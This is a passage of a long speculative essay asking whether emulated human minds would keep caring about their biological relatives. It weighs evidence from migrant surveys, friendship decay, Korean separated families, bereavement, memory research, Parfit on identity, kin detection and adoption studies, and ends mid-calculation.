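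The step Waldinger describes, in which daily life and resources move to the new country, applies fully to emulated minds. The peaks in money sent home that Makina and Masenge found at eight years and Gounder found at seventeen would arrive about three and six days after the scan. Migrants are usually richer than their relatives, whose growing dependence breeds conflict, but for emulated minds the dependence might be reversed. If biological humans kept the wealth that Hanson expects them to start with, a daughter with shares might be able to pay for her emulated father's hardware. He would then go on needing her, as new migrants need the people who helped them leave.

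Migrants tend to picture home as it was when they left, while the people living there know it has changed. A fast emulation's picture of its relatives would stay accurate, but the emulation itself would change. After nineteen subjective years, its daughter would be only a week older, with the same job and the same worries. It might still find her familiar, while she found that the father she had spoken to last Sunday had become a different person.

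Waldinger argues that technology can only partly overcome distance, since no telephone can put Vancouver and Manila in the same time zone. A fast emulation would be separated from its relatives mainly by the difference in speed. A migrant can deal with distance by going home for good, and an emulation could deal with the speed difference by slowing permanently to human speed. If the most attached emulations did that, a later survey of the fast ones would find little interest in biological relatives, and researchers might wrongly conclude that speed had destroyed it. Surveys of migrants can mislead in the same way when they leave out those who returned home.

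If the newest immigrants in the 2006 figures had been away for five years on average and the longest-settled for thirty-five, weekly calling declines by about 4% a year and sending money by about 2%. If those rates held for a hundred years, between 1% and 2% of migrants would still call weekly and about one in ten would still send money. This projection probably exaggerates how fast emulations' concern for their relatives would fade, because the decline partly reflects Cuban travel law, homesick migrants returning home and parents dying, most of which would not apply to emulations. It also assumes that the decline never levels off, although some migrants seem to go on calling for as long as they live. Figures covering thirty years can't show whether they would still be calling after three hundred.

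## Attachment without contact

Calls and money transfers measure how migrants stay in touch with relatives they can still reach, and support them. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed might experience nineteen years between its daughter's weekly visits, with no contact to measure for most of that time. Its love for her would have to last with almost no response from her. People have lived through milder versions of this when they left home, when a border closed behind them, or when someone they loved died.

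### Friends and relatives after leaving school

Roberts and Dunbar (2015), in *Managing Relationship Decay*, asked thirty final-year pupils in a large English city to list every living relative and every friend with whom they had a personal relationship. Twenty-five of them answered again nine and eighteen months into the study. They listed 1,291 people in all and rated how close they felt to each on a scale from 1 to 10. They also named an "inner layer" of people whose help they would seek in a crisis or whose death would devastate them.

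The pupils left school in the fourth month. The typical time since they had last been in touch with a friend rose from one day at the start to 27 days by the end. Closeness to friends fell, while closeness to relatives rose about half as steeply. Of the friends who began in the inner layer, 48.6% were still there after eighteen months, compared with 70.3% of the relatives.

The inner layer held 145 relatives at the start and 142 at the end. About three in ten of the original relatives dropped out, but 40 others moved in from the outer layer. The relatives who dropped out showed no fall in closeness on the ten-point scale, so much of the movement may just be students answering the same question a little differently on different days. Friends who dropped out, however, had become less close.

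The students' strong friendships faded as readily as their weak ones, regardless of how long the friends had known each other. Shared activities did the most to preserve the young men's friendships, and conversation did the most to preserve the young women's. If emulations are like these students, an emulation would be more likely to lose its love for its oldest friend than for a cousin it rarely thought about.

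Larger studies support the finding about friends. *Lonely and connected in emerging adulthood* describes a panel of nearly 37,000 German adults whose contact with friends peaked at age 20 and then fell steeply until 45. The finding about relatives has less support. *The costs of family and friends* (2011) concluded that friendships suffer more than family ties when contact falls, but it appears to use the same 25 students, so it is not an independent replication. Dunbar's later review, *Structure and function in human and primate social networks*, also describes family ties as quite robust. Roberts and Dunbar cite earlier research that found students grew closer to their parents after leaving for university.

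None of these students had lost touch with their families. Fourteen of the 25 still lived with their parents, and the other eleven had gone to universities elsewhere in England. The scale also mixes affection with contact. A score of 1 meant "someone you never see or hear from", so a student who loved her mother but had no way to contact her would have had to choose between reporting her feelings and reporting the lack of contact. This is harmless in a study of school-leavers but unhelpful for an emulation cut off from its family.

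The study also points to new friendships as a cause of fading. During its second half, students who had made more new friends cooled more towards their old friends and relatives. A scanned mind that joined a busy workplace of emulations would presumably make new friends quickly, which could weaken old ties more than the silence from home.

People do seem to try to repair neglected ties. In *Absence makes the heart grow fonder*, Bhattacharya, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) studied mobile phone records from a European country. Among pairs who spoke infrequently, a longer gap between calls led to a longer next call. They interpret this as deliberate repair, though people who haven't spoken for months also have more news. Call length rose only with the logarithm of the gap, so each tenfold increase in the gap added the same number of minutes. If that held over much longer gaps, a gap a thousand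 times longer would add only three times that number of minutes, and the time spent catching up would shrink relative to the absence.

### Seventy years across a closed border

The Korean War of 1950–53 divided families, and ordinary people still cannot phone or write across the border. *Relatives from family separated by Korean War meet for 1st time* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites ministry data showing that, as of late August 2026, 134,848 South Koreans had registered as having family in the North, and 32,948 of them were still alive. The two governments last arranged reunions in August 2018. Families can also search through brokers, but private reunions fell from 283 in 2003 to one a year by 2017.

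Most of the people still waiting were children when they lost their relatives. Yang's *이산가족 4명 중 3명 이미 사망*, a Korean newspaper report from January 2026, gives the survivors' average age as 82.7, so the average survivor was about seven when the war began. About a third are under eighty, so they were young children when the fighting stopped, or not yet born. Seoul Shinmun's *이산가족의 눈물* (2026) describes an 83-year-old woman who has missed her father and older sister for more than eighty years. If that count is right, she was a toddler when they parted and can remember little or nothing of them. Her attachment must come largely from what others told her and from knowing that they existed.

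Few second- and third-generation family members apply, according to Bae's *No. of Separated Family Members Who Died Tops 100,000*. KBS World's *Más de 100.000 personas mueren entre las familias separadas por la guerra* attributes this to their having no experience of the war and feeling no urgency. Based on the totals for the end of 2025 and late August 2026, the register gained about 330 names over that period, while about 1,750 people on it died.

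Parents' attachment to their relatives can move a child to act even after the parents have died. In 2026 a North Korean asked the South Korean ministry to find a maternal uncle, who had died thirty years earlier. The ministry reached one of his children, a 65-year-old who readily agreed to make contact, saying the parents had hoped until their final days to see their relatives again. The two cousins met in a third country that September. The South Korean cousin had never known the relative in the North, so probably acted more out of loyalty to dead parents than affection for a stranger.

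Age and generation are hard to separate here. Segye Ilbo's *'통일 필요' 응답 2년연속 절반 미달* (2026) reports a poll of 1,003 South Korean adults in which more than 60% of the generations that lived through the war and the industrialisation after it thought unification necessary, compared with under 40% of Millennials and Generation Z. But the poll covers the general public, most of whom have no relatives in the North, and people want or oppose unification for many reasons unrelated to family. It shows differences between generations and is only weak evidence about any one person's feelings.

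The register lists only people who wanted a reunion enough to apply, so it leaves out anyone who had already lost interest. It can show that some attachments last seventy years without contact, but not what share of them do. People may also give up on a reunion because the news makes one seem unlikely, even if they still care about their relatives. *More South Koreans give up on reuniting with long-lost relatives in North* (The Korea Times, 2025) reports that in the ministry's 2024 survey, more families had lost hope of a reunion, yet 77.2% named finding out whether their relatives were alive as the most urgent task.

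Uncertainty may keep people attached. Many of these families don't know whether to mourn, and searching gives them a way to act on their feelings. An emulation would have no such doubt, because it could check at any moment that its daughter was alive and well. Kim (2026) reports in *Seoul helping South Koreans record video messages to North Korean family* that the South Korean ministry hoped to film 1,000 messages in 2026, but that deaths and poor mobility made it hard to film the first generation. A fast emulation's relatives would barely have aged, so they would be in no such hurry.

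### Bonds with the dead

Bereaved people stay attached to someone who will never answer. Freud argued in 1917 that mourners must withdraw their love from the person who has died, and many later clinicians treated a lasting bond as a sign that grief had gone wrong. In their 1996 book *Continuing Bonds*, Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman gathered evidence against this view. They found that many bereaved people go on talking to the dead, consulting them about decisions and feeling watched over, while living ordinary lives. Researchers still disagree about whether such bonds help.

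Dewi Rees, a family doctor in mid-Wales, interviewed 293 widowed people and reported in 1971 that nearly half had felt, seen or heard their dead spouse. The experiences often continued for many years but were most common in the first ten years after the death. This suggests that attachment fades somewhat, although people may stop having these experiences without loving their spouse any less.

To a fast emulation, its biological daughter would seem to change so slowly that, like a dead relative, she could not quickly disappoint it. Quarrels about money often sour migrants' ties with relatives, whereas people rarely quarrel with the dead. But maintaining a bond with a dead person takes little sacrifice. Mourners visit graves, keep photographs and perhaps give to a charity, while an emulation might have to give up computing power or oppose its colleagues to protect a living relative. Research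 on grief measures feeling far better than it measures willingness to make such sacrifices.

Mourners also get help from other people who remember the same person, and from the dates and rituals that many societies set aside for remembrance. In many Japanese families, individual memorial services end at the thirty-third or fiftieth anniversary, after which the family honors the dead person together with its other ancestors. By then hardly anyone who knew the person is still alive. There is no custom for remembering someone you knew for five hundred years, because nobody has lived long enough to need one.

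### What people remember after fifty years

Lasting love for a particular person presumably requires some memory of that person. In *Fifty years of memory for names and faces*, Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger (1975) tested 392 American high school graduates, who had left school between two weeks and 57 years earlier, on classmates' names and yearbook portraits. Summaries of the results vary somewhat. According to *Duration of Long-term Memory*, tutor2u's study notes for British students, about 90% could match names to faces after 14 years and about 60% after 47.

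These figures are impressive, since most of the graduates had probably not seen these people in decades. Still, the study compared different people who had left school in different years, and the oldest were in their seventies, so some of the decline may come from ageing brains rather than the passage of time. A steady decay that left 90% after 14 years would leave about 70% after 47, so memory seems to have failed faster in later life. An emulation might avoid this if its engineers left out whatever makes old neurons fail.

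How much people seem to have forgotten depends on how their memory is tested. Seamon and Travis, in *An ecological study of professors' memory for student names and faces*, found that professors' ability to produce former students' names dropped sharply within six months, while their ability to recognise the names stayed perfect. The names were still in memory, but the professors needed a cue to reach them. An emulation that had not thought about a brother for a century might likewise seem to have forgotten him, but hearing his voice or seeing a single photograph might bring back a good deal, including its feeling for him.

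Bahrick also tested how well people remembered the Spanish they had learned at school. In his 1984 results, their knowledge declined for three to six years, then stayed level for up to thirty years before declining again. He called the lasting part "permastore". If attachment behaved the same way, an emulation would lose some of it early and keep the rest for a very long time. But memory of Spanish is a poor guide to attachment to a child. Most people who can name a classmate in a yearbook photograph do not miss her, so recognition can last long after any concern has gone.

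### Two curves that agree for thirty years

Suppose, for illustration, that attachment has a strength that somebody could measure, and that it equals 1 on the day of the scan. It might decay steadily, halving every 60 subjective years:

attachment left = 0.5^(t/60)

Or it might fall towards a floor of 0.6 and stay there:

attachment left = 0.6 + 0.4·e^(−0.044t)

In both formulas t is the number of subjective years since the scan.

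| Subjective years | Steady decay | Decay to a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 500 | 0.003 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.60 |

The curves stay within 0.04 of each other for the first thirty years. Ordinary differences between groups of migrants are much larger than that, so an observer could not tell during this period which emulation was which. At 500 years, one emulation has lost almost everything it felt for its daughter, while the other has kept more than half.

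The gap between the curves is large by eighty years, so a long enough human study could tell these two apart, but its subjects would have to lose touch with someone at twenty and still be answering questions at a hundred. Even that would not settle what happens over a thousand years. If the floor itself halved every thousand years, the emulation would have 0.58 of its attachment left after eighty years instead of 0.61, a difference that no questionnaire is likely to detect. After a thousand years it would have 0.30 instead of 0.60. For any record that a human life can provide, there are two curves that both fit it and then diverge widely.

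Extrapolating from short records can be badly misleading. In Roberts and Dunbar's study, 70.3% of close relatives stayed in the students' inner layer for eighteen months. If that loss continued at a steady rate, closeness would have a half-life of about three years, and fewer than one in a thousand of these relatives would still be close when the students reached 48. That is clearly wrong, since many people of 48 are still close to their relatives. The Korean evidence doesn't establish the rate of decline either. With a 60-year half-life, 43% of a man's love for his sister would remain after seventy-three years, and that might well be enough for him to put his name on a register.

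The choice of curve matters more the faster the emulation runs. At human speed, an emulation would live through forty subjective years while its daughter aged forty years, and would then have 0.63 of its attachment left on the steady curve and 0.67 on the other. At ten times human speed, it would live through 400 subjective years in the same period, and the figures would be 0.01 and 0.60. At a thousand times human speed, it would pass 500 subjective years six months after the scan. All of this assumes that attachment fades with subjective time. If fading depends more on new friendships or upsetting events, the number of years would matter less.

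How much attachment is enough depends on the behavior. An emulation might need strong feelings to spend its wages on weekly visits, but only faint ones to object if someone proposed cutting off its daughter's electricity. Even on the steady curve, reluctance to see her harmed could outlast any wish to talk to her, though at 0.003 little of it seems likely to survive.

### Room for a thousand years of memories

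Neither curve accounts for the mind itself ceasing to work. In his 1994 article in Extropy, Hanson guessed that uploads might reach capacity limits after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. They might "go crazy in some now unknown way" or become less and less able to learn. He compared this to a limit that other software can reach.

The two failures would affect attachment differently. A mind that could no longer learn might keep its early loves intact, as some very old people recall their childhood more easily than last week. It would struggle to take in anything new about its daughter, such as her divorce, but it would go on caring about her. A mind that kept learning by overwriting old memories could stay sharp and useful for much longer, but it would gradually lose its memories of the daughter's childhood. An employer would prefer the second mind, so the more employable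 emulation might also forget more of its past.

A father scanned at fifty, with a daughter of twenty-five, has known her for half his life. After 500 more subjective years, the time he spent with her before the scan would make up less than 5% of his life, and after a thousand about 2%. His memories of her would not necessarily fade in proportion, because people remember a wedding better than ordinary days, and a father who thought about his daughter often would keep refreshing what he knew. But each recollection can alter a memory slightly. After several centuries he might be remembering earlier recollections of her, with much of the original detail changed or gone.

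Short of resetting the emulation to an earlier saved state, engineers could give it more storage or keep records for it to consult. But the emulation could learn from a record that it once loved someone without still loving that person.

### Whether the one who loved is still there

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) provided the best-known philosophical vocabulary for minds that change this much. In his terms, a woman today is psychologically connected to the girl she was at ten to the extent that direct links join them, such as remembering the girl's experiences, carrying out her intentions, or keeping her beliefs, desires or character traits. They are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct links as nearly all actual people have from one day to the next. Psychological continuity needs only overlapping chains of strong connectedness, from today to yesterday,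 yesterday to the day before, and so on.

An 800-year-old emulation could therefore be continuous with the father on the scanning table even if hardly any direct mental links joined them. Connectedness comes in degrees and can fade almost to nothing. The philosopher David Lewis made a similar point in 1976 using the biblical Methuselah. He supposed that no mental link lasts more than 137 years, an arbitrary figure, and concluded that Methuselah's 969 years must contain many overlapping persons. By that reckoning, the person who remembered teaching the daughter to ride a bicycle would be gone long before the emulation's 800th year, though the change would have been too gradual to date to a particular day.

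Parfit argued that the question "is it still him?" may have no deep answer, and that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity. For attachment, it matters which connections survive, and love for a daughter is one of them. An emulation could lose its politics, its sense of humour and most of its memories but still love her, while another could stay recognisably the same man and stop caring about her. Biological relatives who wanted protection would have more to hope for from the first.

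Identity does seem to matter for promises. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who means to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he asks. He tells her to regard the later man as somebody else. An emulation that had promised its daughter lifelong protection might disown its earlier self in the same way, saying that a stranger made the promise eight centuries earlier. Parfit did think that weaker connectedness could weaken a commitment. Christine Korsgaard replied in 1989 that people are tied to their pasts and futures by acting on plans that take years, not just by memories and traits that happen to persist. On her view, an emulation could make the old promise its own by keeping it.

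If the daughter ran at a thousand times human speed, she would live through eight subjective centuries in less than ten months of calendar time. Her memories of her father would therefore be almost as fresh as on the day of the scan, and she would know what he had been like far better than he did.

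## What a copy inherits

Copying an emulated father would not change him, though eight hundred subjective years might leave little of the man his daughter remembers. A copy starts with every memory, affection, grudge and worry the running mind has at that moment, so copying alone cannot weaken attachment. If the father is proud of his daughter when an operator copies him, the copy is proud of her too, and if he is angry with her after a quarrel, she has to make peace with the original and every copy.

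Repeated copying makes no difference either. If an operator replaced an emulation with a new copy of itself every subjective year for a century, the last copy would feel the same about the daughter as an emulation that had lived through the same century without being copied.

Later experience or deliberate tampering could still change what a copy cares about. In his 1994 article, Hanson mentioned crude methods, such as the equivalent of mind-altering drugs or even torture, which an operator could try repeatedly on copies that start out identical until a method worked. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that human values vary enough to make it unnecessary.

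Children are not born attached to particular relatives, so migrant parents have to create a son's feeling for his grandmother in the village through visits, phone calls and stories, which may not work. Hanson thinks copying passes on values much more reliably than upbringing does. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of a human family passed on 70% of its concern for relatives in the old country. After five generations 17% would be left, whereas five copyings in quick succession would preserve all of it. Human generations are therefore a poor guide to emulations that remember their families, though they may be a fair guide to emulations raised without biological relatives.

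### Hamilton's rule and a mind without genes

One reason to expect later copies to stop caring about living humans, apart from the passage of time, is that an emulation has no DNA. It is therefore no longer anyone's biological kin, and it might seem to have lost whatever makes people favour their families.

Evolutionary biology gives this argument its best support. Natural selection seems to punish anyone who pays a cost to help somebody else, yet animals and people help their relatives all the time. The biologist William Hamilton explained this in 1964 by pointing out that relatives share genes, so genes that lead their carriers to help relatives can spread. In the form given in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, a paper on kin recognition, Hamilton's rule is that helping pays, in evolutionary terms, when

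r > c/b

where r is the degree of kinship, c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the person helped. For a parent and child, or for two full siblings, r is one half. For half-siblings it is a quarter, and for first cousins an eighth. A sacrifice that costs the helper one unit of reproductive success therefore pays if it brings a sister more than two units or a cousin more than eight.

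It is unclear what r should be for an emulated father and his biological daughter. It could be zero, since he has no genes, and then Hamilton's rule would never favour a sacrifice for her. Or it could still be one half, if his original's genes are the ones that count. Neither value would determine how he feels about her, because the rule describes the behaviour that selection favours over many generations, and people don't calculate it before helping a relative. Selection shaped the brain that the scan recorded, and the emulation would keep that brain's habits whether or not they still helped any genes to spread, much as people who use contraception still enjoy sex.

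The rule also gives no reason to think attachment fades from copy to copy, because neither the first copy nor the thousandth has any DNA.

### How people recognise a brother or sister

Nobody can see another person's genes, so the brain has to judge kinship from other evidence. *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007) proposed that the brain keeps an estimate of relatedness, called a kinship index, for every familiar person. The index would influence both how willing we are to help that person and how repellent we find the idea of sex with them.

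The study tested two clues the brain might use to recognize siblings. An older child can see its mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child was not there to see its older siblings as babies, so it would have to rely on how long they lived together while growing up.

Of more than 600 participants, most in their late teens or early twenties, 154 reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Generosity toward an older sibling rose with the number of years they had lived together. Generosity toward a younger sibling was higher if participants had lived with the sibling from its birth and were certain that they shared a mother (a correlation of 0.32). Years together also correlated with generosity toward younger siblings, at 0.24, but this dropped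 to 0.04 once the researchers accounted for seeing the mother with the baby. Years together and seeing the mother with the baby also predicted people's aversion to sibling incest, which is a large part of the case for a single index.

The most important result for emulations is that years of living together predicted generosity even towards siblings whom people believed to be adopted or step-siblings. Overall, those years predicted generosity better than beliefs about genetic relatedness did. Lieberman and colleagues caution that their data are correlational, so some other clue that closely accompanies these two clues could be responsible. A correlation of 0.32 also accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in generosity between people. Still, *Family ties*, a paper on households and kinship networks, describes it as the consensus view that humans and other primates rely mainly on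 association to identify their genetic relatives.

Genetic relatedness may matter more when people have little shared history. Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020), in *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, surveyed 196 people who had grown up in contact with full, half or step-siblings. Relatedness made no difference to overall relationship quality when siblings had lived together or met at least weekly, but closer genetic relatives got on better when they met monthly or less. The evidence for the second finding is thin, because only 78 of the 330 completed questionnaires concerned siblings who met that rarely, and apparently just one of those described a full sibling seen only occasionally.

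If kin feeling works in this way, an emulation's love for its brother depends on traces that a shared childhood left in its brain. An accurate scan would capture those traces, and every copy would have them. Losing the body could then weaken the feeling only by changing what the emulation believed about itself, and beliefs about kinship seem to matter less than years of living together. However, no experiment has tested the belief that one is no longer the kind of thing that has a brother, which is different from believing that someone isn't one's real brother.

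An emulation would probably be less attached to relatives it barely knew. It would have no shared childhood with a cousin it met at two funerals, and no memories of a grandchild born after the scan. Its bond with them would rest mostly on blood kinship, which it might easily decide no longer applied.

### Evidence from adoptive families

Adoption is a better test of parental love because adoptive parents usually share no recent ancestry with the child. A strict reading of Hamilton's rule predicts that they will treat adopted children badly. Gibson (2009) therefore expected parents with both adopted and genetic children to favour the genetic ones.

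Most of the evidence has gone the other way. In *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, the sociologists Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007) used a large American survey of young schoolchildren and found that, in simple comparisons, families with two adoptive parents invested more in their children than other families did. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* reports the finding in its title, but it also reviews well-known studies in which stepchildren were more likely than biological children to be abused, neglected and murdered.

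Grandparents provide a useful comparison because they usually have no say in the adoption. Tanskanen, Danielsbacka and Rotkirch (2020), in *Grandparental Childcare for Biological, Adopted, and Step-Offspring*, analysed two large European surveys. In one of them, grandparents in ten countries reported how often they looked after the children of each of their own adult sons and daughters, on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (almost daily). After adjustment for age, distance, income and other differences, the averages were:

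| Adult son or daughter is the grandparent's | Grandmothers | Grandfathers |
|---|---|---|
| Biological child | 1.28 | 1.04 |
| Adopted child | 1.34 | 1.09 |
| Stepchild | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Genes cannot explain why adopted children's families got so much more help than stepchildren's, since most adopted children are no more closely related to the grandparent than stepchildren are. A likelier explanation is that adoptive parents usually choose a child and raise them from an early age, while many stepparents meet the child when they are already half grown. Consistent with this, *Parental Investment by Birth Fathers and Stepfathers* found that fathers who had stayed with the family had the closest relationships, followed by separated fathers and then stepfathers, and that closeness rose with the number of childhood years spent living together.

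The adoption findings have limits. Fewer than a hundred of the grandmothers' adult children in that survey were adopted, so the true value behind the 1.34 estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.07 to 1.62. Tanskanen and colleagues note that agencies screen adoptive parents, that adopted children may need more help, and that a minority are adopted by relatives. Adoptive families are also often better off. *Examination of promotive and protective effects on early adolescent prosocial behavior* compared 386 adopted children with 80 living with their biological parents and found no significant difference in parental warmth, but the adoptive households had more money and safer neighbourhoods. However, some comparisons within American families that have both adopted and biological children found that parents spend less time with the adopted ones.

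An emulated mother would have an advantage over an adoptive mother, because she would already love her child. If many people can form a lasting parental bond with a child who shares none of their genes, losing her genes seems unlikely to destroy a bond she had formed over twenty years.

Hormones may be harder to do without. Tanskanen and colleagues include hormonal cues among the sources of attachment, and Hanson's 1994 article singles out the hormonal regulation of emotions as a detail that emulations would get wrong if they weren't quite good enough. An emulation with that fault might remember its child's first steps perfectly but feel nothing, and every copy of it would inherit the fault.

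### A thousand sons and one mother

Copying an emulation would not weaken its love for its relatives, but they would have to divide their time among the copies. Suppose a company scans a widow's only son and makes a thousand copies of him. If she spent all 16 of her waking hours talking to them, each would get about 58 seconds a day. If she instead held two hour-long conversations a day, each would hear from her once every 500 days, or nearly 1,370 subjective years for copies running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson's article also mentions families of a million copies. Two conversations a day for twenty years would reach fewer than 15,000 of them, or about 1.5%.

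Human families show the same effect on a much smaller scale. In the other survey that Tanskanen and colleagues analysed, which covered nine European countries, the more children a son or daughter had, the less likely grandparents were to look after them. *Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe* also suggests that biological grandparents may invest more than step-grandparents partly because biological grandparents have fewer children and grandchildren to help.

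The mother might not share her time equally. Hanson asked in 1994, "Which copies do I send Christmas cards to?" He thought custom and law would have to settle this, along with which copies to punish for one copy's crime. In his economic analysis of copying, he assumed for simplicity that the original emulation would keep its spouse, its job and unique possessions such as a painting, and that the new copy would start without them.

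That rule settles who owns the painting, but the copy would also remember the wedding. It would begin life in love with a woman who, under an agreement it remembered making, was married to someone else. It would be like a man whose divorce neither partner wanted, except that it couldn't tell itself that the marriage had gone wrong, because it would know the marriage was going well with a man exactly like itself.

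Whether such love lasts without a response probably depends on the kind of love. Parents often go on loving a grown child who has stopped speaking to them, whereas romantic love tends to fade once there is no hope of a reply. So a copied father might go on caring for longer than a copied husband. Separated fathers, the nearest human equivalent, end up less close to their children than fathers who stayed but closer than stepfathers, which suggests that some attachment usually survives. Being able to return favours may also help. Gyuris and colleagues think siblings who meet often are closer partly because they have more chances to do this, and a copy with 58 seconds a day would have very few.

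Copies might also resent one another. In Gyuris and colleagues' survey, full siblings remembered more childhood conflict than half-siblings did. The researchers think this is because full siblings compete for the same two parents, whereas a half-sibling has another parent to turn to. Copies of one man would all compete for the same mother, wife and oldest friend. Siblings further apart in age also remembered less conflict, and copies made at the same moment would have no age gap. But the copies would be adults, and siblings usually compete less once they grow up and leave home.

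If a son is copied a thousand times and the copies mainly want their mother to be safe and comfortable, all of them can have what they want, and any of them could help support her. If they mainly want her company, only a few can spend Christmas with her. Concern for her welfare could therefore survive extensive copying, and it is also the kind of attachment that might protect biological humans.

### Loyalty among copies

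Copies would also have each other for company, and might come to care more about one another than about the family they remember. In 1994 Hanson expected wide variation, with some families of copies perhaps very loyal, while others "might fight constantly".

There are good reasons to expect copies to be loyal to each other. They would share every memory up to the moment of copying, and would find each other unusually easy to predict and therefore to trust. They would probably also agree about politics and religion. If Hamilton's rule counted copies as it counts identical twins, r would be 1, twice its value for a daughter, and the rule would favor helping a copy whenever the copy gained more than the helper lost.

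The evidence on siblings suggests that the brain would not automatically recognise a copy as close kin. An emulation has no memory of growing up alongside its copies or of seeing its mother nurse them, so by the clues that Lieberman and colleagues studied, a copy is a stranger. Resemblance may also be a clue to kinship, but their model includes it only with a question mark. Copies might still become devoted to each other through shared memories, work or a belief that they are the same person, but the automatic part of family feeling would favour a brother over a copy.

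There are also reasons to expect copies to treat each other as separate people fairly soon. Each would feel only its own tiredness and spend only its own wages. A copy that makes a sacrifice for another remembers the sacrifice but never experiences the benefit, so ordinary learning would discourage it from doing so again. Copies that agree about how the world should be run could still disagree about which of them should get the better job. Hanson thought that a copy in a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different, including in its values. He compared this to identical twins, who he said differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. Twin research since then gives his claim about twins little support. Thomas Bouchard and colleagues reported in 1990 that twins raised apart were about as alike as twins raised together. If copies did try to be different,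 some might do so by caring less about the relatives they share, and others by keeping in closer touch with them.

Copying alone would probably produce groups less loyal than devoted siblings but closer than polite rivals. But some writers, notably Carl Shulman, think deliberate selection could produce far more loyal groups.

Loyalty to a copy clan need not weaken loyalty to the family, since all the clan's members remember the same mother. But a copy's colleagues could weaken it. Hanson suggests that employers might copy whole teams that work well together. A copied engineer would then wake among colleagues who remember the same years, run at the same speed and fully return his friendship, while his mother would have less than a minute a day for him. In Roberts and Dunbar's study, the students who made the most new friends grew most distant from the people they had left. A copied engineer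 wouldn't even need to make new friends, because his old ones would be copied with him.

Separation of this kind could matter to humans outside the family. Hanson argued in 1994 that short people do not rise up and kill tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall, and that violence is more common between groups that live apart or have different cultures. A copy clan that lived and worked mostly with other emulations would live apart from humans, even if every member loved its mother. The clan would also have ties to fewer humans than a group of unrelated people would. A thousand unrelated people with fifty relatives and close friends each could have ties to as many as 50,000 humans, but a thousand copies of one man would have ties to the same fifty, and a loyal clan could easily agree to spare those fifty in a conflict with everybody else.

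## What children and grandchildren of migrants keep

Every copy of an emulated father would remember his living daughter, but a mind that grew up as an emulation would not. Surveys of migrants' children and grandchildren are the nearest evidence on whether such a mind could come to care about her. If emulated children are as rare as Hanson expects, this evidence applies to a small minority of emulations at first, and possibly to a larger share if their society lasts long enough to replace its founders.

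### What Los Angeles parents passed on

In *Inheriting the Homeland*, Soehl and Waldinger (2012) studied how immigrants' grown children had acquired ties to countries where many of them had never lived. They used the children's answers to a 2004 telephone survey of 4,655 adults aged 20 to 40 in greater Los Angeles. Interviewers called extra people from the region's largest immigrant groups, such as Mexicans, Koreans and Filipinos, so that each group would be big enough to study.

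Parents can set an example by sending money home, or pay to take a child to their home village. They can also give the child the means to keep up ties independently, chiefly the language and a knowledge of local customs. Soehl and Waldinger traced these influences with a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together in which the same variable can be an outcome in one equation and a cause in another. For instance, speaking Korean at home could depend on how the parents grew up, and could in turn make a grown daughter more likely to visit Seoul.

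The model covered five kinds of activity and loyalty. Childhood exposure to the home country had a strong effect, but the effect varied by tie. Parents passed on particular skills, loyalties and contacts, and a child could receive some without the others. Sending money, which grows out of family relationships, followed a different pattern from emotional attachment to the country. Soehl and Waldinger therefore say that parents do not transmit a "coherent package" of cross-border ties.

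The finding makes sense because each tie has its own requirements. Sending money requires spare income and a relative who could use it. Visiting requires the fare and, for noncitizens, confidence about getting back in, but a person can feel Mexican without any of these.

Some of the apparent effect of upbringing may come from the relatives themselves. A poor grandmother in Puebla gives both her daughter and her grandson a reason to send money, even if the daughter never mentions it. The survey also relied on grown children's accounts of their parents' habits, and people who still visit may remember their childhood trips better.

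*After the transnational turn* (Waldinger, 2021) reports from the same survey that about 80% of immigrants' grown children still had relatives in the country of origin. While 60% had grown up in homes that sent money there, only a third had ever sent any themselves. About 13% had never visited, sent no money and took no interest in the country's politics. Another 16% had sent money, visited as adults and followed its politics, and the remaining 71% had some but not all of these ties. Only about half of those who had sent money had both of the other ties.

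An emulation raised by people who remembered a biological family might, like the descendants of migrants, inherit only some of their feelings and habits towards that family. It might speak fondly of its founder's daughter but never contact her. Or it might help pay her living costs because everyone in its household always had, yet feel nothing when she fell ill.

Meeting relatives doesn't always strengthen attachment to them. Waldinger cites studies of family visits in which young people who thought they were bilingual discovered that they knew only the Spanish or Korean used at home. Others remembered the lizards and the squat toilets, and one Dominican American was glad to go "back home to civilization". In one Mexican town, the relatives thought the visitors had become Americans. An emulation might react as these visitors did to a household whose members spend a third of their lives asleep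 and much of the rest cooking and washing.

### Weak links between one tie and another

Fokkema, Lessard-Phillips and colleagues (2012) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *The Link Between the Transnational Behaviour and Integration of the Second Generation*, partly from the same interviews. They combined the Los Angeles data with a similar New York survey and looked at sending money, visiting, and following media aimed at the parents' ethnic group. Americans seemed to follow an "all or nothing" pattern, with about 89% having little or no involvement and 11% scoring high on all three.

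Among adults of Turkish, Moroccan and former Yugoslav descent in eleven European cities, about 81% had little involvement with their family's country of origin. Another 15.5% watched a good deal of ethnic television but scored only moderately on visits and sending money, and 3.7% scored high on both.

Fokkema and colleagues also found that a single underlying dimension ran through the three activities, which sounds very like a package. But their figures allow a rough calculation of how tightly the activities hang together. Each activity has a loading, meaning its correlation with the common dimension. In the American data the loadings were 0.66, 0.71 and 0.68, so the dimension accounts for this share of all the variation:

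(0.66² + 0.71² + 0.68²) / 3 ≈ 0.47

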